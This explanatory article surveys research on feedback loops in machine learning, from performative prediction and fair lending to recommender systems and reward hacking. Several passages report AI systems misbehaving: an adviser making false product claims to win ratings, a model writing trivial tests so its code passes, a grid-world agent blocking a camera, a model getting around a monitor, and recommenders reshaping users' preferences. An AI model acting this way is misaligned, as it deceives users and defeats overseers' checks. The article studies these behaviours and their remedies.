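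In the extreme version, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is one half or less, and 0 whenever it is higher. A model retrained only on the latest data then alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no single model is stable. Farina and Perdomo instead consider a mixture of models. They use no-regret learning methods, whose average loss over time comes close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight. Picking at random among all the models such a method has produced gives an approximately stable mixture, however strongly or abruptly people respond to predictions. In the extreme example, a learner that starts at 1/2 and then predicts the average of all outcomes so far gives 1/2, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, with ever smaller swings away from one half.

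That is a strong result about prediction, but a stable model can still lead to bad decisions. If the outcome in this example is death and a prediction above one half triggers life-saving treatment, half the patients still die. The radiotherapy model also becomes stable after one round of retraining, when it predicts 60 percent survival for slow-growing tumours and 20 percent for fast-growing ones. If the centre treats only patients with predicted survival above 50 percent, those predictions remain exactly right, and more retraining will never restore treatment for patients with fast-growing tumours.

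A stable model can be bad at predicting the data it brings about. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable model has the highest loss of any model, when each is measured on the data it brings about. Retraining reliably converges to this worst model when εβ/γ is between one half and one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable models are close to the best ones when the loss is well behaved and the model's influence on the data is weak, but many deployed systems have a strong influence.

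### What survives strong feedback

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, asks what happens then. He assumes that the average outcome for an item is

outcome = a × signal + b × prediction.

The stable signal is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the deployed model, such as the quality of a video. The constant a gives its strength, and b is the strength of the feedback. A platform promotes videos with a high predicted watch time, for example, and the promotion increases how long people watch them. If the platform retrains by minimising squared error, the new prediction equals the average outcome, so

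new prediction = a × signal + b × old prediction.

The predictions stop changing when they equal a/(1 − b) times the signal. Each round multiplies the remaining error by b, so the error shrinks as long as b is between −1 and 1. A negative b describes self-defeating predictions, such as a forecast of light traffic that draws more drivers onto the road. With b = −0.5, the error changes sign each round and halves in size.

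Now take a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, so the prediction has nine times the weight of the signal. Suppose video A would settle at 8 minutes of watch time and video B at 4, but the first model predicts 2 minutes for A and 10 for B.

| Retraining rounds | Error left | Prediction for A | Prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 11 | 31% | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 22 | 10% | 7.4 | 4.6 |

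A overtakes B in the eleventh round, and after 22 rounds about 10 percent of the original error is left. The error fades because each round keeps only 90 percent of the old prediction and adds a little more of the signal. But if the platform retrains once a month, B stays ahead for most of a year, and the error can do damage in that time.

If b is 1.2, the error grows by 20 percent each round. Hardt controls it with regularization, a penalty on large predictions. Adding δ × prediction² to the loss divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. With δ = 0.5, the error factor becomes 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, and retraining converges again. For a = 0.1, the predictions settle at one third of the signal, which is 2.7 minutes for A and 1.3 for B. They rank the videos correctly but are too low, because the penalty keeps every prediction below the observed average. Under this model, people actually watch A for 4 minutes.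 Such predictions are good enough for a platform that only needs to rank videos, but not for a bank that needs an actual default rate.

For rankings, Hardt also proposes rescaling all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. If the signal has some weight and b is positive, the ranking then converges to the signal's ranking however large b is, but more slowly when the feedback is stronger. He extends the argument to feedback that changes over time and to language models that train on earlier models' output.

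The result covers some cases that the older convergence condition does not. It allows the model to change how often each kind of item appears, by any amount short of removing it, and in some cases it allows b to be above 1. In the simplest case, with one item and no penalty, both theories require b to be below 1, so the older theory already covers the click that is 90 percent ranking and 10 percent quality.

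The reassuring conclusion about rankings also depends on b being the same for every item. If b varies, each item settles at its own a × signal/(1 − b). Suppose the signal contributes 0.8 minutes to A and 0.4 to B, but B gains more from promotion because it has a flashy thumbnail. If b is 0.8 for A and 0.95 for B, A settles at 4 minutes and B at 8, so retraining converges to the wrong order. Hardt derives the formula for this case and notes that the stable point may no longer align with the signal.

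"Stable" also means only that the signal does not depend on the model, so the signal may include a prejudice that viewers already had. If doctors keep sending pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care whatever the model predicts, the benefit of that care is part of the stable signal, and retrained models will keep rating these patients as low risk.

### Why patrols can still run away

In the patrol model, by contrast, an area with a slightly higher crime rate eventually receives every patrol. This does not contradict Hardt's theorem, because the patrol model violates two of the theorem's assumptions.

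Hardt's learner estimates an average outcome for each kind of case. If a platform shows a video ten times as often, it gets ten times as many records, but the average watch time per showing does not rise just because there are more records. The patrol log adds up incidents, so more visits directly produce a higher score. Roughly,

incidents logged = crime rate × number of patrols.

The crime rate here multiplies the model's influence, whereas Hardt's signal is added to it. A district with no patrols records no crime, whatever its crime rate, so the count contains no stable signal. With the earlier rates of 10 percent in A and 11 percent in B, a department that started with an even split and then allocated patrols in proportion to the latest counts alone would send about 99 percent of them to B after 50 rounds.

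In Hardt's terms, calls from residents add a stable signal to the count. Dividing incidents by visits makes b zero, provided patrols do not deter crime. With enough data, one round of retraining would then give the right rates.

The theorem also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing. The patrol model breaks this assumption too once patrols stop visiting A.

Most of Hardt's results also assume unlimited data, but in practice a system may collect little data about items that people rarely see. The songs at the bottom of the music site's chart were still available, but few people scrolled down to try them, and the chart ranked songs by total downloads instead of downloads per listener. Early luck could therefore last for the whole experiment. A platform that predicts watch time per showing accounts for how often each video is shown, but if it only ever displays its top hundred videos,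 it gets no new data about the rest. Random exploration, which Jiang and colleagues recommend to keep interests from becoming extreme, could also correct bad first estimates of those videos.

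## What one-step decision rules do to people later

Random exploration can give a lender good repayment estimates for every kind of applicant, but the lender still has to decide whom to accept, and that decision changes people's finances. Researchers call a decision's effect on a person's later condition its delayed impact. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models this effect for a single round of lending. A bank lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold. Borrowers who repay gain points, borrowers who default lose points, and refused applicants keep their scores. The model then gives the change in each group's average score.

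### Two break-even points

In their experiment, Liu and colleagues set the gain from repayment at 75 points and the loss from default at 150. For a borrower who repays with probability p, the expected change is

75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150.

This is positive only if p is above two-thirds. The lender has its own break-even point. If a default costs it four times what it earns on a repaid loan, it makes money only when p is above 80 percent. If a default costs ten times as much, p has to be above 91 percent.

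An applicant with a 75 percent chance of repaying would therefore gain about 19 points on average from a loan that neither lender wants to make. The gap also protects borrowers, because the lender starts turning applicants down well before the point where its loans would lower scores on average. Liu and colleagues prove that a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score, provided that its break-even point is higher than the borrowers'. They think it usually is, since a bank loses the amount it lent when a borrower defaults but earns only the interest when one repays.

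### The outcome curve

The outcome curve relates the share of a group that gets loans to the change in the group's average score. In an invented example, group A has 100 people, split into five bands of 20 with repayment chances of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 percent. The lender accepts the safest band first. It earns one unit on each repaid loan and loses four on each default.

| Share of A accepted | Chance of repaying in the last band accepted | Change in A's average score | Lender's profit on A |
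|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | +10.5 | +10 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | +4.5 | −30 |
| 80% | 30% | −12.0 | −80 |
| 100% | 10% | −37.5 | −150 |

The curve rises while each additional borrower has a better than two-in-three chance of repaying, and then falls. It crosses zero when the lender accepts about 65 percent of the group. At that point the group's average stagnates, and beyond it the average falls, which Liu and colleagues call active harm. They call it relative harm when a group does worse than it would under a lender that only maximised profit. That lender would accept 20 percent of A, for a gain of 10.5 points, so accepting 60 percent causes relative harm even though the average still rises.

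Many proposals for fair lending would require the bank to accept the same share of each group, a rule known as demographic parity. Suppose there is also a group B, in which 80 percent of people have a 95 percent chance of repaying and the rest have a 50 percent chance. The bank picks the shared acceptance rate that earns it the most, which depends on how large B is.

| Size of B | Most profitable common rate | Change in A's average score |
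|---|---|---|
| Same as A | 40% | +12.0 |
| Three times A | 60% | +4.5 |
| Four times A | 80% | −12.0 |

The larger B is, the more it costs the bank to reject B's reliable borrowers, and the more bad loans it will make in A to avoid rejecting them. The same rule can therefore help or harm a minority, and harm is more likely when the minority is small.

Another rule, equal opportunity, requires the bank to accept the same share of those who would repay in each group. With B four times the size of A, the bank would accept 60 percent of A, and A's average would rise by 4.5 points instead of falling by 12. But Liu and colleagues found that neither rule is better in every case. Equal opportunity can also lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would with no rule.

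### What the rules did to real credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, using repayment rates for white and Black borrowers at each score. When a default cost the lender four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score. Equal opportunity and profit maximisation had about the same effect, and neither lowered that average. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the three rules lowered it.

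A harsher penalty for the bank made the fairness rule safer because a very cautious bank has more room to increase lending to A before it does any harm. In the invented example, a bank with the ten-to-one ratio would lend to nobody in A on its own, because even the best band falls just short of the 91 percent repayment rate it needs. With B four times as large as A, demographic parity would make the bank accept 20 percent of A, for a gain of 10.5 points. A bank that underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays also has more room to lend to that group before it does harm.

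The experiment uses real scores and repayment rates, but it assumes the changes in score instead of tracking borrowers. The model also treats a refusal as harmless. Liu and colleagues note that a refused application can lower a score slightly, and a refused applicant might also turn to a more expensive lender. Liu and colleagues suggest that a lender with a good model of outcomes should drop the parity rules and raise the disadvantaged group's average score directly, up to a set limit on lost profit. In the example, the bank would have to give up ten units of profit to increase lending from 20 percent of A to 40 percent.

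### When the rounds repeat

Looking at only one round of lending leaves out what later happens to people whose scores have fallen. Suppose ten borrowers each have a 70 percent chance of repaying. On average they gain 7.5 points, so the loans look beneficial. But if three of them default, those three each lose 150 points, and the bank may refuse them next time. In this model only a repaid loan raises a score, so borrowers who are refused cannot recover, even though the group's average can keep rising.

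In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues simulated longer runs using Google's *ML-fairness-gym*, a set of components for building small simulations. According to *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which presents a newer lending simulator, they found that single-step analysis failed to predict long-term behaviour even with only two groups and a fixed pool of applicants.

Later simulations show that early results can mislead in either direction. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023) simulated a lending policy for 200 steps, starting from real credit-score distributions. Loan and repayment rates differed widely between the two groups for the first 20 steps. After that the rates settled close together, so an early auditor would have rejected the policy over differences that mostly disappeared.

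*Simulating Eutopia* reports the opposite problem. Lenders whose objective included equal opportunity left between a fifth and a quarter of each group without a loan, and the disadvantaged group's access to loans kept declining throughout deployment. Only an objective that measured fairness by people's outcomes, rather than by the lender's decisions, kept the groups close over the whole run. This agrees with what Liu and colleagues recommended, but it comes from one simulated economy, and the paper describes the simulator as a test-bed, not a universal recipe.

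### Users who leave

A lender's applicants may also stop applying. In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues simulate applicants who opt out after repeated unjust refusals or after seeing how their peers fare. Leaving is even easier with products that people use voluntarily, such as the speech recogniser that loses non-native speakers.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, work out when this kind of loss feeds on itself. For each group,

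users next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers,

and the share who stay falls as the model's errors for that group rise. Small differences in retention add up. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group settles at 10,000 users if 90 percent stay each time, but at 2,000 if half stay. Each new model then minimises the average error over whoever is left, so the larger group counts for more.

The simplest example starts out fair. Half the users need the answer −1, half need +1, and the model must give everyone the same number. It answers 0, so both groups have the same error and leave at the same rate. If one group gains a small lead in numbers, the best answer on average shifts toward what that group needs, fewer of its members leave, and its lead grows by about 10 percent a round at first. Eventually the model gives that group exactly the answer it needs, and 98 percent of the other group's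 users leave each round. This happens even though the model trained at each step is the best fit to its data.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose a training method that ignores every case whose error is below a cutoff and penalises the rest by the square of the excess. The developer needs to know roughly how small the smallest group might be, but not who belongs to which group. In a simulated task with two groups, accuracy on one group usually fell rapidly after about 300 rounds under ordinary training, while the new method kept it at about 80 percent.

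They also tested the method with online workers, who retyped tweets written in African-American English or standard American English with help from an autocomplete system, then answered a survey about it. There were 1,000 responses. For the African-American English tweets, the new method raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share who said they would keep using the system from 70 to 85 percent. For the other tweets, both figures fell slightly.

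The workers were assigned a dialect they may not have spoken, and some who said they would stay might not have done so. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated the effects over time from these answers because a live experiment would have cost too much. They warn that noisy or malicious data also produce large errors, so the method can give extra weight to an attacker's data.

### Rating advice before anyone has followed it

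The lending model is a reason to check whether an AI assistant's reward falls when its answers later harm users. A profit-maximising bank did not harm its borrowers on average, because it lost money when they defaulted. Users, however, often rate an assistant as soon as the conversation ends. If a shopping assistant falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution, the customer may give it a high rating and discover the mistake when the television arrives. The reward then includes no penalty for the false claim comparable to the bank's loss from a default.

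Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of delaying the rating. They trained small language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and courses. In each case, only the adviser could see a table listing the price and eight features of each of three options. The customer, a larger language model, asked questions, chose one option or none, and rated the adviser. It gave the rating immediately after the conversation in one version, and in the other only after it had received information about how the choice had turned out.

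The researchers scored the real result separately. A purchase that failed the customer's requirement scored −1, and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a purchase at the best price is worth making only if the product is more likely than not to be suitable. Satisfaction rose during training with both immediate and delayed ratings, but the real result fell below zero with immediate ratings and rose with delayed ones. In one example, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The adviser trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did, while the adviser trained on delayed ratings said that none did.

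Liang and colleagues then tried both kinds of shopping adviser on 200 people, using ten scenarios and replies that they had generated beforehand.

| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
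| Regret rate, from whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the data in the first row would see almost no difference between the advisers, and would slightly prefer the worse one. The effect also appeared outside shopping. On a separate benchmark, training on immediate ratings made one model slightly more sycophantic (inclined to tell users what they want to hear), while training on delayed ratings made it slightly less so.

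Letting people suffer from bad advice in order to collect better ratings would be slow and sometimes unethical, so Liang and colleagues had a language model simulate the consequences. They argue that the simulation can be useful even if it is inaccurate. An adviser can change what customers expect by talking to them, but this cannot improve the simulated outcome if the simulator is not given the conversation. Withholding the conversation removes the incentive to deceive customers, but probably not every incentive to exploit the simulator's mistakes. If the simulator consistently overrated expensive laptops, for instance, an adviser could still earn higher ratings by recommending them.

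### Where assistants differ from lenders

People choose whether to use an assistant, and they can ignore its advice. Users who find out that its recommendations keep being bad should leave, which puts some pressure on the developer that a lender's captive applicants cannot exert. But users may not find out. People in the shopping study were about equally satisfied with both advisers until someone told them the outcome. If those who discover a mistake leave, the next round of ratings will come mostly from people who noticed nothing wrong.

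Advice is also harder to score than a loan. A loan has a due date and an agreed amount, and the shopping study had a table of right answers. Someone who asks whether to change careers may not know for years whether the advice was good, and will never know how the other choice would have gone. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture decisions that unfold in several stages.

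Even in the shopping study, some outcomes stayed hidden. Participants who bought nothing got no new information before giving their second rating, and their result counted as zero even if one of the three products would have suited them. An adviser that wrongly put someone off a good television therefore left no evidence of its mistake, just as a bank leaves none when it refuses a reliable borrower.

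## Prediction that drifts and optimization that exploits the loop

The shopping adviser trained on immediate ratings made false claims because they raised its score. The patrol log also became distorted, but only as a side effect of sending officers to district B. The patrol model had no score that improved when they went there. A learner with a score is harder to analyse, because training can favour any change in the data that raises the score, including changes its designers never considered.

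### Two definitions of the best model

When predictions influence outcomes, "the best model" can mean two things. One is the performatively stable model, at which retraining settles:

θ_stable = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ_stable).

The other is the performative optimum, the model with the lowest loss after its own deployment has changed the data:

θ_optimum = the θ that minimises the average loss ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θ).

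A model is stable if no other model would predict better on the data that results from deploying it. Finding the optimal model means testing each candidate on the data its own deployment would produce, so a model can score best by making people easier to predict.

The earlier example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how this happens. In it, predictions pushed two groups' outcome rates apart until retraining settled at 75 and 25 percent. With squared error as the loss, the performative optimum predicts about 83 and 17 percent. The table gives the figures for the group with the higher outcome rate, and the other group's figures mirror them.

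| | Prediction | Actual rate | Loss from chance | Loss from wrong prediction | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Performative optimum | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0.0044 | 0.1833 |

The loss from chance is the error that remains even when a model gives the right probability. It is largest for a 50–50 outcome and shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. The optimum overstates the probability, which makes people's outcomes more certain and reduces the loss from chance by more than the error the overstatement adds. A calibration check would expose the overstatement, because the outcome occurs less often than predicted. Ordinary retraining would also undo it, since the next model would predict 77 percent and later ones would return to 75. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that the optimum need not be stable.

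*Performative Power* (2022) separates two ways of lowering the loss, learning and steering:

loss after deployment = loss on current data + change in loss because the data move.

Learning reduces the loss on current data, while steering changes the data so that the loss is lower. If a developer replaces the stable model above with the optimum, the loss on current data rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The data then shift in response, which lowers the loss by 0.0111.

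Steering requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed yet, which is information that retraining does not use. Perdomo and colleagues assume that developers usually lack this information, but a developer can get some of it without studying people, by trying several models and keeping the one that scores best.

### Hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines what happens when training includes that kind of selection. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change in a learner's input data caused by its own outputs. For example, a news recommender that has to predict clicks can score better by predicting better or by changing who its users are and what they like. Such a shift can be welcome. The purpose of a collision warning system is to make drivers brake in time, which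 changes the system's own data.

Krueger and colleagues describe incentives in terms of what a learner could gain and what it would learn to do.

- An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the learner's score. A recommender has an incentive to drive some users away if their clicks are harder to predict than other people's.
- The incentive is revealed if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. Otherwise it is hidden.
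- The learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way. It may fail to pursue a revealed incentive because the behaviour is too hard to learn.

Developers routinely hide incentives from models. For example, they keep the test set out of training because a model would score better if it memorised the answers. The danger is that a developer may unknowingly rely on an incentive staying hidden, then reveal it by changing the training method, even if the way the model is scored stays the same.

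### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests" simple enough that a learner should pursue any incentive that training reveals.

One test is a prediction task in which the learner predicts two random numbers, A and B, in each round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for a single round is zero for each. But if the learner's prediction for B is above 0.5, A will be zero in the next round. Predicting just over 0.5 for B adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error. If A normally has a variance of 1, the next round's expected error falls by 1. This trick therefore lowers the total expected error over two rounds, but a learner passes the test by ignoring it.

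The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a reinforcement learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the learner half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates averages zero, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers trained the learner to maximise only its current reward, so it passes the test by defecting.

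Ordinary training passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, overwrites the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The task and the score stayed the same, but the learners now often failed the tests. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals between rounds of copying.

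Selection favours results that earlier behaviour made possible. If a learner happens to predict 0.6 for B, A is easier for it to predict in the next round, so it looks better than its rivals and gets copied without any individual learner needing to look ahead.

A longer time horizon cannot fully explain the failures, because they occurred even when the copying took place after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also acts on a correlation between cooperation and current reward. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so its current reward tends to be higher.

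They tested this with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, using no weight on future rewards and no outer selection. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, most of its records of cooperation came from rounds after it had cooperated, when the reward was zero, and most of its records of defection came from rounds after it had defected, when the reward was −0.5. This made cooperation look better than it would have if both actions had been compared after the same previous move.

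This result is fragile. Only 10 of 30 runs failed, and only because the researchers fixed the starting state and gave the learner one invented memory of a defection that went badly. Without these conditions, it always learned to defect. Some failures still lasted through runs of 50,000 steps. These failures resemble the click log in which the top item looks best because of its position, and they show that a biased record can produce behaviour that appears to plan ahead.

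### A recommender that selects its users

Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article a visitor will click and selects the one to show at the top of the page. Visitors become more interested in the topic shown there. They also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them.

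The simulation is built so that the site's users change under any recommender. The researchers tested whether selection would add to this change by comparing 20 networks trained in the ordinary way with 20 in which the less accurate networks were regularly replaced by copies of the more accurate ones. They repeated the comparison 20 times. With selection, accuracy rose faster, the mix of users and their interests changed faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. Typically, after a few hundred steps, almost all visitors belonged to a single type.

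A more accurate recommender might change its users more just because it shows them more of what they like, so the researchers also compared networks with equal accuracy. Selection caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 percent, and at low accuracy it caused less. A developer who tested only weak models would have had no warning of the effect in strong ones. The pattern held only when the user types started out about equally common and the mix of users changed faster than their interests, so it may not apply to every platform.

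The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit, so selection no longer favours the one that did it. This brought behaviour in the unit tests close to that of ordinary training, although small populations with very short intervals still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. In the recommender simulation, it did not noticeably reduce the extra change. Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the site come to have different users, so a network moved between them faces a different task each time.

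### A company as the outer loop

A company that chooses between versions of its recommender can play the same role as population-based training. Engineers train several versions, give each to a random group of users, keep the one with the most engagement and build the next versions from it. These steps correspond closely to population-based training, but the comparison is an inference from the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, who did not study any company's releases.

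Suppose versions A and B both learn only to predict the next click. Version A gets 10 clicks per 100 items every week. Version B gets 9.5 in its first week, but it gradually narrows its users' interests and gains 0.3 clicks each week. A one-week trial favours A, but an eight-week trial favours B, which averages 10.55. Neither version had an objective beyond the next click, and the company may never learn why B won.

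The length of the trial therefore acts as the time horizon of the whole process. Companies have good reasons to run long trials, since a short one can reward clickbait that people tire of within a month. But a long trial also gives the system credit for changes in the users themselves.

The company could reshuffle users between versions every week, a form of context swapping. Users whose interests B had narrowed would then spend the next week with A, so A would share the benefit. But the company could no longer tell which version had caused lasting harm, since each user would have used all of them. It could instead keep the groups fixed and judge versions on something the recommender has less influence over, such as surveys about whether people value their time on the site.

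### Recommenders trained for long-run engagement

On some platforms, this incentive arises without an outer loop, because they use reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over many visits. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) simulates a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and earns a reward for clicks. In the simulation, left-wing users who see right-wing articles become more likely to click on left-wing ones afterwards, and right-wing users who see left-wing articles become more likely to click on right-wing ones. This rule is a simplified version of findings from studies of polarization among social media users.

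With left-wing users, the trained recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session showing centrist and left-wing articles, which let it identify the type of user. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It then switched to left-wing articles, which now got more clicks. It did the opposite with right-wing users, and mostly showed centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategy with types of user that were not in its training.

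Kasirzadeh and Evans call this user tampering. Under their definition, a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations could not change people's preferences. A recommender can therefore change people's tastes without exploiting user tampering, as long as its choices don't depend on that change.

The strategy did not earn much extra reward. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with the source that had done best, got about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. The result is also encouraging for anyone designing an alternative, since avoiding the tampering would have reduced engagement very little, at least in this simulation.

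*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) measured the trade-off in a different simulation. Its users gradually adopt tastes that are convenient given what they expect to see, and some tastes make their choices more predictable and therefore more profitable for the recommender. The researchers scored each recommender by how well the items users chose suited their current tastes, the tastes they had at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations.

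| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by initial tastes | Score by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A platform that measured only engagement, the first column, would choose plain reinforcement learning. By the other two standards, plain reinforcement learning led users to choose things they would otherwise have had no interest in. The penalty, which lowers the reward when items suit people's new tastes better than their old or undisturbed ones, reversed this effect but reduced engagement by about 30 percent.

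The short-sighted recommender also changed people's tastes, though less. Jiang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about accurate recommenders in general. Removing a recommender's incentive to change people's tastes therefore does not prevent it from changing them.

A real platform cannot observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Penalised training worked nearly as well with these estimates. The estimates inflated the unpenalised recommender's combined score from 6.33 to 8.91, but it still scored below the penalised one. An operator could therefore use the estimates to compare designs, but not to certify that a design is harmless.

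Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on the incentive. The penalty also depends on a debatable idea of what is natural. Someone who discovers jazz through a good recommendation has moved away from their initial tastes, so the penalty would apply to the recommender.

### Evidence from real users

These simulations assume that recommendations change preferences and then show that a learner can exploit this effect. Evidence from real users mainly concerns whether the effect exists. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments by Pennycook and colleagues in which seeing a false news story once made people more likely to believe it later, unless the claim was extremely implausible. They also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues, who found that the range of items a recommender offered its users narrowed over time. That is a change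 in recommendations rather than in tastes, though it could plausibly narrow tastes too.

Krueger and colleagues also discuss a study of 50,000 American internet users by Flaxman and Goel, who found that people who used social media and search engines saw more opposing views, whereas a simple filter bubble would show them fewer. These people were also further apart ideologically. Krueger and colleagues take this to mean that exposure to opposing views may even be counterproductive, but the study found a correlation, and people with strong views may use these services more.

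None of this shows that a deployed recommender has learned to change people because doing so improves its objective. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice. One likely reason this influence is hard to measure is that the definition used by Kasirzadeh and Evans requires a comparison with a world in which recommendations don't affect preferences. A feasible field trial would randomly assign people for several months to one of two recommenders that differ only in how far ahead they optimize, and measure the participants' interests outside the platform. Few people outside the platforms could run such a trial.

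### Short-sighted training with outside approval

If the problem is that a learner gains from what its actions make possible later, one remedy is to train it only on immediate rewards. A purely short-sighted learner is of little use for long tasks, however. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the safety benefit by having an overseer supply the foresight. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action a_t that maximises

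r_t + γr_(t+1) + γ²r_(t+2) + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Under MONA it favours the action that maximises

r_t + approval_t.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer gives it without seeing the outcome, so an action that sets up a later trick gets no extra approval unless the overseer already thinks the action is a good idea.

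MONA is a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in an unintended way through two or more steps, none of which would have been enough alone. In one experiment, a language model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced correct but trivial tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. With the same rewards, MONA produced a lower measured score but better results on high-quality tests that the model never saw.

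In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one block into a hole, after which a camera would end the game. Agents that optimized over many steps used one block to obstruct the camera so they could score twice. Fully short-sighted agents with good approval scores did the task as intended. With noisy approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to succeed at all, but an intermediate horizon could still produce the intended behaviour. In a third task, ordinary training taught a model to get around a monitor, but MONA did not.

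How much useful skill a model loses under MONA depends on whether the measured reward was right. In the programming task, the model lost only reward that it should not have earned, but in a game such as Go, where winning is well defined, it would lose real skill. Farquhar and colleagues point to a famous AlphaGo move that experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved of it, so a model trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. The researchers present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people cannot follow, and do not recommend it for current systems, where they think developers can still find and fix most reward hacking.

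MONA also does not address single-step tricks, such as telling users what they want to hear. Liang and colleagues reduced that problem in their shopping experiment by showing raters the outcome, but MONA requires that the overseer not see it. When Farquhar and colleagues made approval depend on outcomes, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and using its result as the approval, multi-step hacking returned.

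The two remedies suit different situations. The shopping adviser could not change whether a television had 8K resolution, so learning the outcome made the rating more reliable. For a recommender, the outcome is its users' later engagement. The recommender can raise that engagement by changing the users, and delayed feedback would reward it for doing so.

One version of outside approval would reward a recommender according to a fixed model of what each user liked at the start. Kasirzadeh and Evans discuss this idea and object that the model would go out of date. Someone who became interested in politics for their own reasons would keep getting recommendations chosen for their old interests. Updating the model from the user's clicks would solve that, but would also let the recommender influence its own reward again.

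Selection between models could undermine MONA in the same way. The learners in the prisoner's dilemma were short-sighted too, and copying the most successful ones was enough to make them cooperate. If a developer trained ten agents with MONA and released the one with the best final results, the choice would depend on the outcomes that the training had left out. Selecting among ten candidates would have a weak effect, but the effect would build up if the developer repeated the process for every new version.

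## Reinforcement learners whose behaviour decides what they learn from

MONA changes how training rewards an action, but a learner still gets rewards only for the actions it takes. A learner with a mistaken policy can therefore avoid the experience that would correct it. It can also run into the consequences of its mistake, and the next round of training then corrects the policy.

### A greedy choice between two options

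Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between option A, which succeeds 50 percent of the time, and option B, which succeeds 60 percent. It does not know these rates. It tries each once, then always picks the one with the better average so far.

The chance that A succeeds and B fails on the first try is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent. A's average then starts at 100 percent and B's at zero. As the learner keeps choosing A, A's average falls toward 50 percent, but it stays above zero because it includes a success, so the learner never tries B again.

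If both options fail at first, which also happens 20 percent of the time, the learner picks at random until one succeeds, then stays with that one for the same reason. A succeeds first in 5 out of 11 such cases. The total chance of staying with the worse option forever is therefore at least 29 percent.

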